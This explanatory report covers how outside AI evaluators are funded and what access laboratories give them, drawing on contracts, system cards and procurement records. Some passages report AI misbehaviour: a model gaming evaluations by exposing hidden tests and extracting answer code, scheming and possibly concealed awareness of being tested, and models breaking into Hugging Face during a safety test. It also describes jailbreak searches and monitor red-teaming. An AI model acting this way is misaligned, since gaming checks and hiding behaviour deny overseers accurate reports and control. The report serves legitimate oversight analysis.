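# The Economics and Capacity of Independent AI Red-Teaming Firms

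## What outside evaluators do and who they are

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models, or their developers' safety practices, and does not belong to any developer. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens. They also look for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developer did not intend, and for ways around a model's safeguards. The field is small, with a handful of non-profits, some young companies and, more recently, a few large consultancies. Evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and developers give it voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that testers therefore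 "have to stay on their good side".

### One assessment, from contract to publication

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a California non-profit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model that summer.

METR (2026) ran the test under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from contracts of this type. Under these terms, the evaluator may use its results for non-commercial research but must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Anything an unreleased model writes counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offers its assessors money or free use of its models, regardless of what they find. METR accepts the free use but declines the money, as it states in *How we recommend assessing risks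 of loss of control*.

Evaluators receive different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, as a customer would. White-box access also lets them see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or activations (the signals inside the model as it runs). Grey-box access covers everything in between, and METR had this kind of access to Sol. Through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, METR could query the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training) and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual refusals. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which ordinary users often cannot see. OpenAI also provided a set-up guide for its coding tool, Codex, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

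METR's main instrument is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in terms of human working time. METR collects software tasks and records how long people need for each, mostly by paying contractors to do them. The model attempts every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. In its usual form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours therefore means even odds on work that takes a person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours.

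A low score may reflect a weak model or a weak test, so evaluators work on elicitation, which means using the tools, prompts, training and computing budget that bring out a model's full ability. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released in November 2025, on 170 tasks. It allowed 32 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, its largest budget up to then, but performance improved little beyond 5 million. METR also tried the model in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools, and got worse results than with its own scaffold. As a further check, it removed seven faulty tasks, which raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. None of this changed METR's assessment of risk.

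Sol's results were hard to analyze because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task it put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR usually scores such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Scoring them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Seven months earlier, scoring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating attempts as successes instead of failures had raised its estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

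METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks. It relied on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company whose model it was testing.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed and approved METR's text before publication, and METR did not change its conclusions in response. Laboratories also summarise outside findings in the system card, the document they publish with a model to report its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the evaluators SecureBio and Irregular a few paragraphs each, written by OpenAI, and describes OpenAI's own tests at much greater length.

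### Four services that share a vocabulary

People in the field use "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "audit" loosely, though the services behind the words support quite different claims.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Evaluators want to test without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. SecureBio therefore tested Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The result is usually a score compared with a human baseline. For example, on 350 virology questions that SecureBio wrote, OpenAI recorded 55.5% for Sol, while 36 expert virologists had averaged 22.1%. OpenAI treats all such results as lower bounds, since better prompting or further training might draw out more capability.

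Red-teaming a model's safeguards requires leaving them on. The tester acts as an attacker and looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. A single jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a gap, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that they work, because the result covers only the attacks the testers tried in the time they had. Testers can also target the systems around a model. METR, for example, has red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents inside the companies.

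An outside evaluator who reviews a company's own risk report checks its argument and may run no tests. METR did several such reviews for Anthropic in the year before October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI bought a similar service, which it calls methodology review, for its gpt-oss models. Anyone can download these models' weights, so a malicious user might retrain them to do harm. Simulating this took infrastructure that few outsiders have, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and had assessors criticise the method over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Reviewers can catch bad inferences this way, but they have to work from the company's data.

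In an audit against a standard, the auditor checks whether a company meets criteria that someone else set in advance, and the public is supposed to be able to rely on the result. METR's test of Sol fell short on both counts, as METR acknowledged. The threshold came from OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI would also have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something closer to an audit. It borrows from auditing practice in other high-stakes industries and would have evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. But the evaluators would still start from the developer's own claims, so the value of the check depends heavily on how demanding those claims are.

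### The suppliers

Three of the best-known evaluators are non-profits. METR focuses on autonomy and loss of control, and SecureBio focuses on catastrophic biological risk. Transluce, a research lab, studies behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test). It also builds open tools for this kind of research, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

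TIME once described Apollo Research as a non-profit, but Apollo's *About Apollo* now describes it as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. It is also building a security product for monitoring AI agents. Apollo specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Scheming is hard to test for because a model that recognises a test may behave well until it ends. Apollo also examined GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it knew it was being tested. Sol may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without writing it down, and the transcripts alone cannot show which.

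Irregular, a company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests AI models' offensive hacking ability. It gave Sol 197 challenges to find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, and one of the flaws it found let read-only users alter and delete data in a widely deployed database system. Goodfire, also a company, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations for clients.

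Gray Swan and Haize Labs entered the field by developing ways to attack models. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan, which opened an online arena in 2024 where members of the public competed for prizes by breaking models' safeguards. Haize Labs wrote software that generates such attacks automatically. AI laboratories can do some of this work themselves. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many requests, and it has also trained its own attacker model, GPT-Red.

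The consultancies bring size and long lists of corporate clients. Anthropic named Accenture as one of its evaluators in October 2026, and the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its customers. The consultancies have also benefited politically, because some White House officials and AI executives consider the established safety groups too close to the leading laboratories (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, complained that many existing evaluations measure performance and neglect matters such as how often a model's code introduces security flaws. His criticism is fair for commercial software but less relevant to scheming or pathogen design, where the specialists have a record of published work on frontier models.

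Government institutes run many of the same tests but do not sell them to laboratories, and they answer to ministers instead of clients or donors. According to an interview on Lawfare, the American institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, on the view that research by companies and universities was not enough. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Sol and tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. This access, too, came through a partnership with OpenAI, so public status does not remove the dependence that Chan described. The two sectors also overlap, since METR works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

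### From GPT-4 to embedded staff

METR's list of its model evaluations starts with GPT-4 and Claude on March 17, 2023. METR was then a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. By September 2026 the list had fifteen reports, twelve of which involved the model's developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could evaluate without permission because anyone can download their weights.

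In 2024 Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme. A year later, outside testing was a routine part of OpenAI's launches. OpenAI listed METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. It also said that assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates.

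Much of this testing still took place just before release, which evaluators came to think was too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before its public release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal these risks.

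In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR gave each company a private report and then published a joint one, the first Frontier Risk Report. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), podcast host Rob Wiblin discussed the findings and argued for testing unreleased models.

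In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. By September, the heads of several laboratories were calling for embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside a laboratory with access to its internal systems, records and people. On September 18, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. A consultancy that also sells a laboratory's products would struggle to meet the second condition.

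Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and on November 5 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. On November 16 OpenAI named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce agreed to six weeks from early December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme much narrower, and Transluce agrees that its own access does not compare with an employee's.

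## Who pays for outside evaluation

The four organisations that OpenAI named as embedded assessors in November 2026 are funded quite differently. METR runs on donations and doesn't accept cash from AI companies. Transluce, also a non-profit, took no payment for its pilot. Apollo Research brought in investors at the start of 2026 and still receives some philanthropic support. Goodfire is a company, and it reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI that would have ended its status as an outside evaluator.

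Payers vary just as much in what they expect in return, and those expectations affect which risks an evaluator studies, what else it sells and how far ahead it can plan.

### A count from 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) gives the broadest picture of this funding. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces each one to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. It classes 68% of the 519 evaluations it mapped as internal, meaning the developer's own. That leaves about 166 from outside organisations, or a little over two per system card. The same outside organisations recur across developers, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

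The researchers also tested whether the funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. Such a test distributes the same funding at random and checks how often the result is as concentrated as the real pattern. The real funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would predict, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources appearing repeatedly.

This concentration of funding is fairly weak evidence that something is wrong, because nobody gives grants at random. A donor who worries about pathogens will fund the few groups able to test models for that risk, and this alone would concentrate grants. But if a handful of funders support most of the field, one foundation's change of strategy can reduce funding for several evaluators in the same year, and a risk that those funders overlook may get no outside testing.

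The study is presented as a preliminary mapping, and its numbers have limits. It counts a quick automated test the same as months of expert work. The count also depends on what each developer chose to cite, so it probably misses work that no developer took part in, such as METR's reports on Chinese models. The largest gap is in the funding data, because the researchers could trace only what evaluators and funders disclose. If some laboratories pay evaluators under confidential contracts, the overlap between funders and the companies under test is larger than the study shows.

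### Donations

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its first large funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative at the conference organisation TED. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR publicly lists a broad range of donors but not the amounts they gave, so readers cannot tell whether one donor supplies half the budget.

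METR's refusal of industry money extends to individuals. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Without this rule, a company could support METR through its staff. The rule probably costs METR a good deal of money, because people who have grown rich at AI companies and worry about the technology would be natural donors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, is one of METR's donors. Public money therefore reaches evaluators through donations as well as contracts, and a donation leaves the recipient much freer to choose its work.

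METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising. Its evaluations of DeepSeek and Alibaba models, for example, depended on such funding. The developers did not commission them, and a rival laboratory would have had little reason to pay for results that anyone could read for free. Methods such as the time horizon are also hard to sell, because anyone can use them once METR has published them.

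Organisations that depend on donations risk losing their funding. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies safety methods for AI, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that draws on Redwood's tax filing. These figures probably exaggerate the drop, because American non-profits often record a grant covering several years as revenue in the year the donor promises it. Redwood's assets, which are a better guide, fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, and it spent $2.9 million in 2024. At that rate, the remaining assets would last a little over two years, which is long enough to keep researchers employed but too short to promise a five-year programme without risk.

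Donors also have interests, even when they ask for no particular result. People who give to METR presumably think humanity could lose control of AI, so METR has some reason to keep drawing attention to that risk, just as a firm that sells to a laboratory has some reason not to alarm it. But at least in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported the less alarming answer.

### Fees from laboratories

OpenAI offers every assessor money, free use of its models, or both, arguing that the field needs stable funding to keep going. It promises to pay regardless of the findings, which rules out a bonus for a favorable report but doesn't affect whom it hires to assess the next model.

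OpenAI has not disclosed the amounts it pays under this policy, and its contracts make it hard for assessors to do so. The contract excerpts it published treat the agreement's terms and conditions as confidential, which would normally cover the price, so an assessor would need OpenAI's consent to disclose its fee. Although OpenAI published the policy in the name of transparency, outsiders can find out whether a laboratory pays an evaluator much more easily than they can find out the amount.

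In the excerpts, OpenAI's agreements call the assessor a "Supplier" and its results "Supplier Work Product", and in some agreements the supplier holds its research rights only under a licence from OpenAI. Those rights exclude commercial use, so an evaluator cannot recover its testing costs by selling the findings to, say, an insurer or a bank that plans to use the model. Its only income from the work is what OpenAI agreed to pay, and it would have to run a new test for any other customer.

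Anthropic pays METR no fee but has given it access and free tokens, as have OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The clearest public example of an evaluator that does accept fees comes from mathematics.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems that take experts many hours to write. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organisation approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, which commissioned 300 questions. OpenAI owns all 300 and has access to the questions and solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50.

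OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark that would be used to test its own models, and received most of the answers. The holdout of 50 questions limits the damage this could do. If a developer trained a model on the solutions it held, the model should do much better on those questions than on the 50 it had never seen, and Epoch could spot the gap. Rival developers got no such access, so comparisons between their models and OpenAI's are uneven even if OpenAI never misused the material. FrontierMath measures mathematical skill, but the same arrangement would matter more for a safety benchmark on hacking or virology, where a developer might prefer a low score.

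Epoch has since set out its approach to paid work in *Support us*. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it does not subsidise its clients, and it spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. Laboratory fees therefore pay for work that laboratories would never commission. Epoch also commits to disclosing sponsorships and data-access agreements with industry. However, staff time goes first to questions with a paying customer, which Epoch tries to limit by favouring partners it can learn from. Epoch also holds some semiconductor and AI shares in a diversified portfolio, so it gains a little when the industry does well, whoever its clients are.

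### Free tokens and borrowed desks

An evaluator that refuses a laboratory's money can still depend on its help. The main example is METR, which receives free tokens from laboratories. At the budget METR set for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a single pass through its tasks could use up to 5.4 billion tokens. METR also uses free tokens for its research and engineering, so they cover part of its ordinary running costs as well as the tests of each company's own models.

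Transluce set similar limits on what it accepts from OpenAI for its six-week pilot there. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment, but OpenAI covers computing and supplies devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. It is hard to see how else the pilot could work. OpenAI would not let outsiders copy an internal model to their own machines, and if it charged them to use the model on OpenAI's machines, it would earn money from its own inspection.

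In-kind support is a cheap way for a laboratory to obtain an assessment, because tokens cost their maker less than the list price and a desk costs very little. But it is less flexible for the evaluator than cash. A cash donation can pay for a virologist or a month of work on an unpopular question, while credits for one company's models mostly pay for running those models. The amount of support can also determine how much testing is done, since an evaluator that runs out of tokens has to ask for more or stop. And because the laboratory can end the arrangement without breaking any promise about payment, the evaluator again needs to stay on good terms with it, as Lawrence Chan described.

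METR's rule against industry money is narrower than it may sound. No AI company pays its salaries, and none could bankrupt it by cancelling a contract. But several companies together supply what it needs most for its experiments, and METR doesn't put a monetary value on that support in its public account.

### Investors and the products they expect

Apollo Research began as a philanthropic project under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and provides legal status for a project that lacks its own. When it announced itself in 2023, it said it might become a company. In January 2026, it spun off from the sponsor as a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026).

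Apollo argued mainly that a non-profit would struggle to meet the fast-growing demand it had seen for its research and evaluations. It also expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it. A charity cannot sell shares, so it has to persuade donors to pay for growth in advance, while a company can raise money from investors in return for a share of its future profits.

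Apollo's research and software had come out of charitable work, so it would have been unfair to give them to private shareholders for free when Apollo changed from a non-profit to a company. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted, and the new company bought it from the non-profit at that price. The non-profit's remaining money is meant to support its original mission, for example through research on scheming or the governance of loss-of-control risks. Apollo did not announce the price of the intellectual property or the size of its seed round, the first substantial sale of shares in a young company. The investment firm 50Y led the round, and investors offered more money than Apollo wanted to take.

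The investors are funding Apollo's monitoring product, which a separate team is building, starting with tools for coding agents. Apollo's years of evaluating how models hide what they are doing should help it build a product that detects this behavior. Philanthropy still pays for Apollo's governance work and part of its research.

Apollo's choice of first customers could create a conflict of interest. It is giving priority to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", and the laboratories it assesses fit that description better than almost anyone. If one of them bought the monitor, Apollo could be judging the safety of a company whose defences it had sold. The organisers of September's open letter on embedded evaluation wanted to rule out this kind of second relationship. Sales to other businesses would instead make Apollo less dependent on any laboratory. Apollo plans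 to reach that broader market later, so the conflict may be worst in the early years, when each large customer matters most.

Apollo has tried to protect its mission through its board. It reserves the third seat, and the sixth once the board grows to that size, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts. He holds one of three votes, and two mission directors on a board of six would still be a minority. Unless their mandate includes a veto, mission directors cannot block a decision that suits the investors without other directors' votes.

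Irregular shows the same pressures on a larger scale. It has raised $80 million in venture capital and reports revenue in the millions. Its investors are presumably betting on a much bigger market for AI security, since selling tests to a few laboratories and ministries would not usually attract that much money. The laboratory work would then serve as research and proof of skill for the larger business. That is good for the quality of Irregular's hacking tests as long as both lines of business need the same experts. If their needs diverge, the evaluations will compete for staff with the faster-growing line.

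A large venture capital round frees a company from fundraising for a few years, which is more security than most grants offer, but the company must then grow, raise another round or be sold. The buyer can be an AI laboratory. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI, but its shareholders may accept the next offer. Nobody can buy METR this way, because a non-profit has no shares to sell.

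### Government contracts

Public procurement is the only part of this market with published prices. The largest single package comes from the European AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 it sought contractors for a €9.08 million programme in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post that encouraged safety groups to bid, gives budgets for four of the lots: €2 million for cyber offence, €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and €1.2 million for harmful manipulation. The other two lots, covering sociotechnical risks and a software interface for testing AI agents, share the remaining €2.28 million.

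The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice requires contractors in the five lots on specific risks to hold workshops with the AI Office to model how a harm might come about and to set thresholds for concern. They must also bring existing public tests into the Commission's framework and build new ones that stay private to the Commission, so that developers can't train their models on the questions. In addition, they write a standard procedure for assessing risk, brief officials on new developments and, on request, carry out more complex evaluations such as uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model improves people's performance at a harmful task.

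FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project with SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors, including EquiStamp. If the contract is worth the full €1.8 million budget, that comes to €600,000 a year, or an average of €100,000 for each of the six organisations. That might pay for one specialist but will not support a laboratory of virologists, so the members need other income.

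The Commission hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI in late 2025 to build tools for judging the risk of loss of control, according to procurement records reported in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). This appears to be the tender's loss-of-control lot. METR describes its AI Office contract as a small part of its income, which fits the size of that lot's budget. The consultancy Technopolis and partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO won the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs until the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis announced a price.

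British records are more detailed. In them, the AI Security Institute's most frequent supplier is Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. It first worked for the institute from February to April 2024, on cyber evaluation and advice, under a contract awarded without competition. Contracts Finder (2024), a government register, shows that officials later raised the contract's value by half, from £195,434 to £293,151. Two more contracts started on the same day that September. One, which Contracts Finder lists at £459,000, paid for a plan to test models for catastrophic misuse, question sets for the tests, and arguments for why the questions were sound. The other paid for new attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and its Contracts Finder notice specifies weekly meetings between a Pattern Labs team and an institute researcher.

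These contracts are a rare indication of what such a company charges. The first cost about £24,000 a week, and the later two cost almost the same per week if they ran for their full nine months. The notices do not list how many people did the work, so a daily fee per person cannot be calculated, but at that rate the team probably included several specialists. The price seems to have held steady for more than a year.

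Officials also had little choice of supplier at first. They awarded one contract directly to Pattern Labs because, for technical reasons, no other company could supply the service, according to a notice on the procurement site Find a Tender. They gave the same reason for hiring Turing Innovations in March 2024 to do red-teaming with human experts, according to Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024). By July 2025 the institute could choose among several bidders. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized businesses, for a contract worth £2.5 million at first and up to £5 million in all. The winner was the British arm of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for only 20%. The contract also covered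 more general research, so some of the bidders may not have been able to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

The institute has also bought evaluations indirectly. It hired Smarter Society for £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations, which it hoped would "massively increase" the number in its collection. Most of that money presumably went to the people who wrote the tests, although the Contracts Finder (2025) notice lists only the total. The institute gave a smaller contract to the British AI company Faculty, which mapped how an attacker might abuse commercial models and what safeguards were in place (Contracts Finder).

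In the United States, the main buyer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In August 2025, NIST signed agreements with several suppliers to develop tests of what AI models know about chemical and biological weapons. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* values the agreement with Battelle, a large research contractor, at $3 million. These are basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future orders but do not oblige the agency to place any. Signature Science (2025), another supplier, describes the $3 million as a ceiling on orders, and the suppliers may well share it. SecureBio's agreement has the same ceiling, but Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* shows commitments of only $331,800, or 11% of that amount.

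For cyber tests, NIST placed an order under an existing framework for cybersecurity support and reserved it for small businesses. It received two bids and chose Analygence, at up to $2,095,338 for one year, according to HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts. Buying this way is quick, but it favours companies already in the framework over AI specialists that have never sold to the government.

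| Buyer | Winner | Value | Term | What the money buys | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | FAR.AI and partners | €1.8m budget | Three years | CBRN risk models, tests, red-teaming | FAR.AI |
| European AI Office | METR, EquiStamp, Epoch AI | €1.8m budget, if this is the loss-of-control lot | Awarded late 2025 | Tools for judging loss-of-control risk | The Irish Times |
| European AI Office | Technopolis and partners | No price announced | January 2026 to end of 2028 | Sociotechnical risk models and tests | Technopolis Group |
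| UK AI Security Institute | Pattern Labs | £293,151 | February to April 2024 | Cyber evaluation and advice | Contracts Finder |
| UK AI Security Institute | Pattern Labs | £459,000 | September 2024 to June 2025 | Test plan and questions on catastrophic misuse | Contracts Finder |
| UK AI Security Institute | Pattern Labs | £459,875 | September 2024 to June 2025 | New attacks and defences | Contracts Finder |
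| UK AI Security Institute | Turing Innovations | £160,750 | Signed March 2024 | Red-teaming with human experts | Find a Tender |
| UK AI Security Institute | Smarter Society | £2.3m | October 2024 to March 2025 | Running a fund for outside evaluations | Contracts Finder |
| UK AI Security Institute | Faculty | £298,630 | November 2024 to March 2025 | Threat models of commercial systems | Contracts Finder |
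| UK AI Security Institute | Rethink Priorities UK | £2.5m, up to £5m | Signed July 2025, no end date listed | Cyber and autonomy research and tests | Find a Tender |
| NIST | SecureBio | $331,800 committed, $3m ceiling | August 2025 to August 2026 | Chemical and biological tests | Federal Compass |
| NIST | Analygence | Up to $2,095,338 | One year from September 2025 | Cyber test tasks | HigherGov |

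The amounts are small next to private capital. The entire European tender, which covers six areas of work, is about an eighth of what Irregular has raised from investors. The contracts are also less secure than their headline values suggest. Most of the British ones lasted under a year, and the American ones set spending ceilings but commit the government to very little. An evaluator can hire with some confidence on a three-year European contract, but has reason to use contractors or reassign existing staff for a nine-month one.

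Governments mostly buy components for evaluations, such as question sets, threat models and advice. Civil servants then decide which model to test and what to do with the result. This suits evaluators that are good at making tests, and it lets them sell the same test several times. SecureBio has used its Virology Capabilities Test in work for OpenAI and will now fit it into the Commission's framework, alongside new tests and studies of how human experts perform (SecureBio, 2026). Reuse keeps costs down, but a regulator learns less from a test that developers already run before every launch. The private tests in the European contracts avoid this problem, but they are worth less to the supplier, which cannot publish them to build its reputation or offer them to a second customer.

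SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes its American and European contracts as steps towards making evaluation a permanent part of how governments oversee AI. If so, they also leave a few suppliers with ties to both the governments and the companies being overseen. SecureBio and Irregular test OpenAI's models before release and have built tests for governments. METR advises the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can impose large fines on AI companies, and those companies supply METR's tokens and decide which of their unreleased models it may see.

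## What laboratories let evaluators see

A laboratory can give an outside evaluator as little access as any customer has, or nearly as much as its own researchers have. Access falls into rough levels, and each higher level lets the evaluator answer a new question but exposes something the laboratory would rather keep private. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed description of these levels, based on published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open models.

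### From the public interface to the staff

An evaluator with access only to the public interface can't test a model until it is released. It can then find out what an ordinary user could do with the safeguards in place, but not how much ability the safeguards hide. Rate limits may also leave it with too few results for sound statistics. The laboratory risks very little, but it gets no outside warning before release.

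Early checkpoints let evaluators test a model while the laboratory can still change its plans. OpenAI has given such versions to outsiders since GPT-4. A series of checkpoints from one training run is more useful than a single one, because it shows when a behaviour appeared. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model may later stop writing such thoughts down, so the final version can show no sign of a behaviour that was visible in an earlier one. Sharing checkpoints takes the laboratory little extra work, since it can serve them through the same interface as a finished model, but it reveals what the laboratory is building and how far it has got.

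A version of a model with the safeguards off, like the one SecureBio used for its virology tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, lets evaluators see abilities that refusals would hide. The risk to the laboratory is that a dishonest evaluator, or someone who steals an evaluator's password, could use the same model for help with a cyberattack.

The raw chain of thought can help explain a model's failures. For example, it sometimes shows whether a model that got a question wrong was unable to answer it or withheld the answer. Competitors could also use the reasoning text to train their own models to imitate it.

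Charnock and colleagues classify all the access described so far as black-box, because the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads text. By their definition, METR's test of Sol was black-box. People who call such access grey-box overstate its depth.

In this stricter sense, grey-box access includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own data. The evaluator can then test what the model could do if someone set out to modify it, which gives a more reliable upper limit on its abilities. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves. Fine-tuning also creates a risk for the laboratory, because the work may produce a data set that removes a model's safeguards, which would be useful to an attacker.

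Grey-box access can also include the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. These numbers save a great deal of testing. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer with probability p. An evaluator who can only sample must run the prompt n times and count, which gives an estimate with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular answer, an evaluator who can only sample outputs needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) can add them up along the answer and calculate its probability directly. This covers only that exact wording, so the evaluator still has to think of other ways the model might phrase the same thing.

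Charnock and colleagues warn that the same numbers can reveal part of the model's design. In its last step, a typical language model turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens or more. Because this step is a fixed linear calculation, the scores can vary in only h independent directions. An outsider who collects enough complete sets of scores can count those directions and learn h, which is a clue to the size of the network.

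White-box access lets an evaluator see a model's activations and its gradients, which describe how small internal changes would alter the output. The evaluator can then look for signs that the model internally represents a statement as false while asserting it, or alter the activations directly to bring out behaviour that no prompt would trigger. This is the most dangerous kind of technical access for the laboratory, because a skilled outsider might reconstruct parts of the model or even steal its weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for the methods' value came from open models.

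Training records help explain why a model behaves as it does. An evaluator can check whether the company's training tasks rewarded cheating, or how much of the data covered subjects such as virology. Anthropic has reported that its own reviews missed some training environments with bad incentives, as Charnock and colleagues noted in September. Training records also contain the recipes that competitors would most like to copy. A random sample would reveal much less, since this kind of data is sensitive mainly in bulk.

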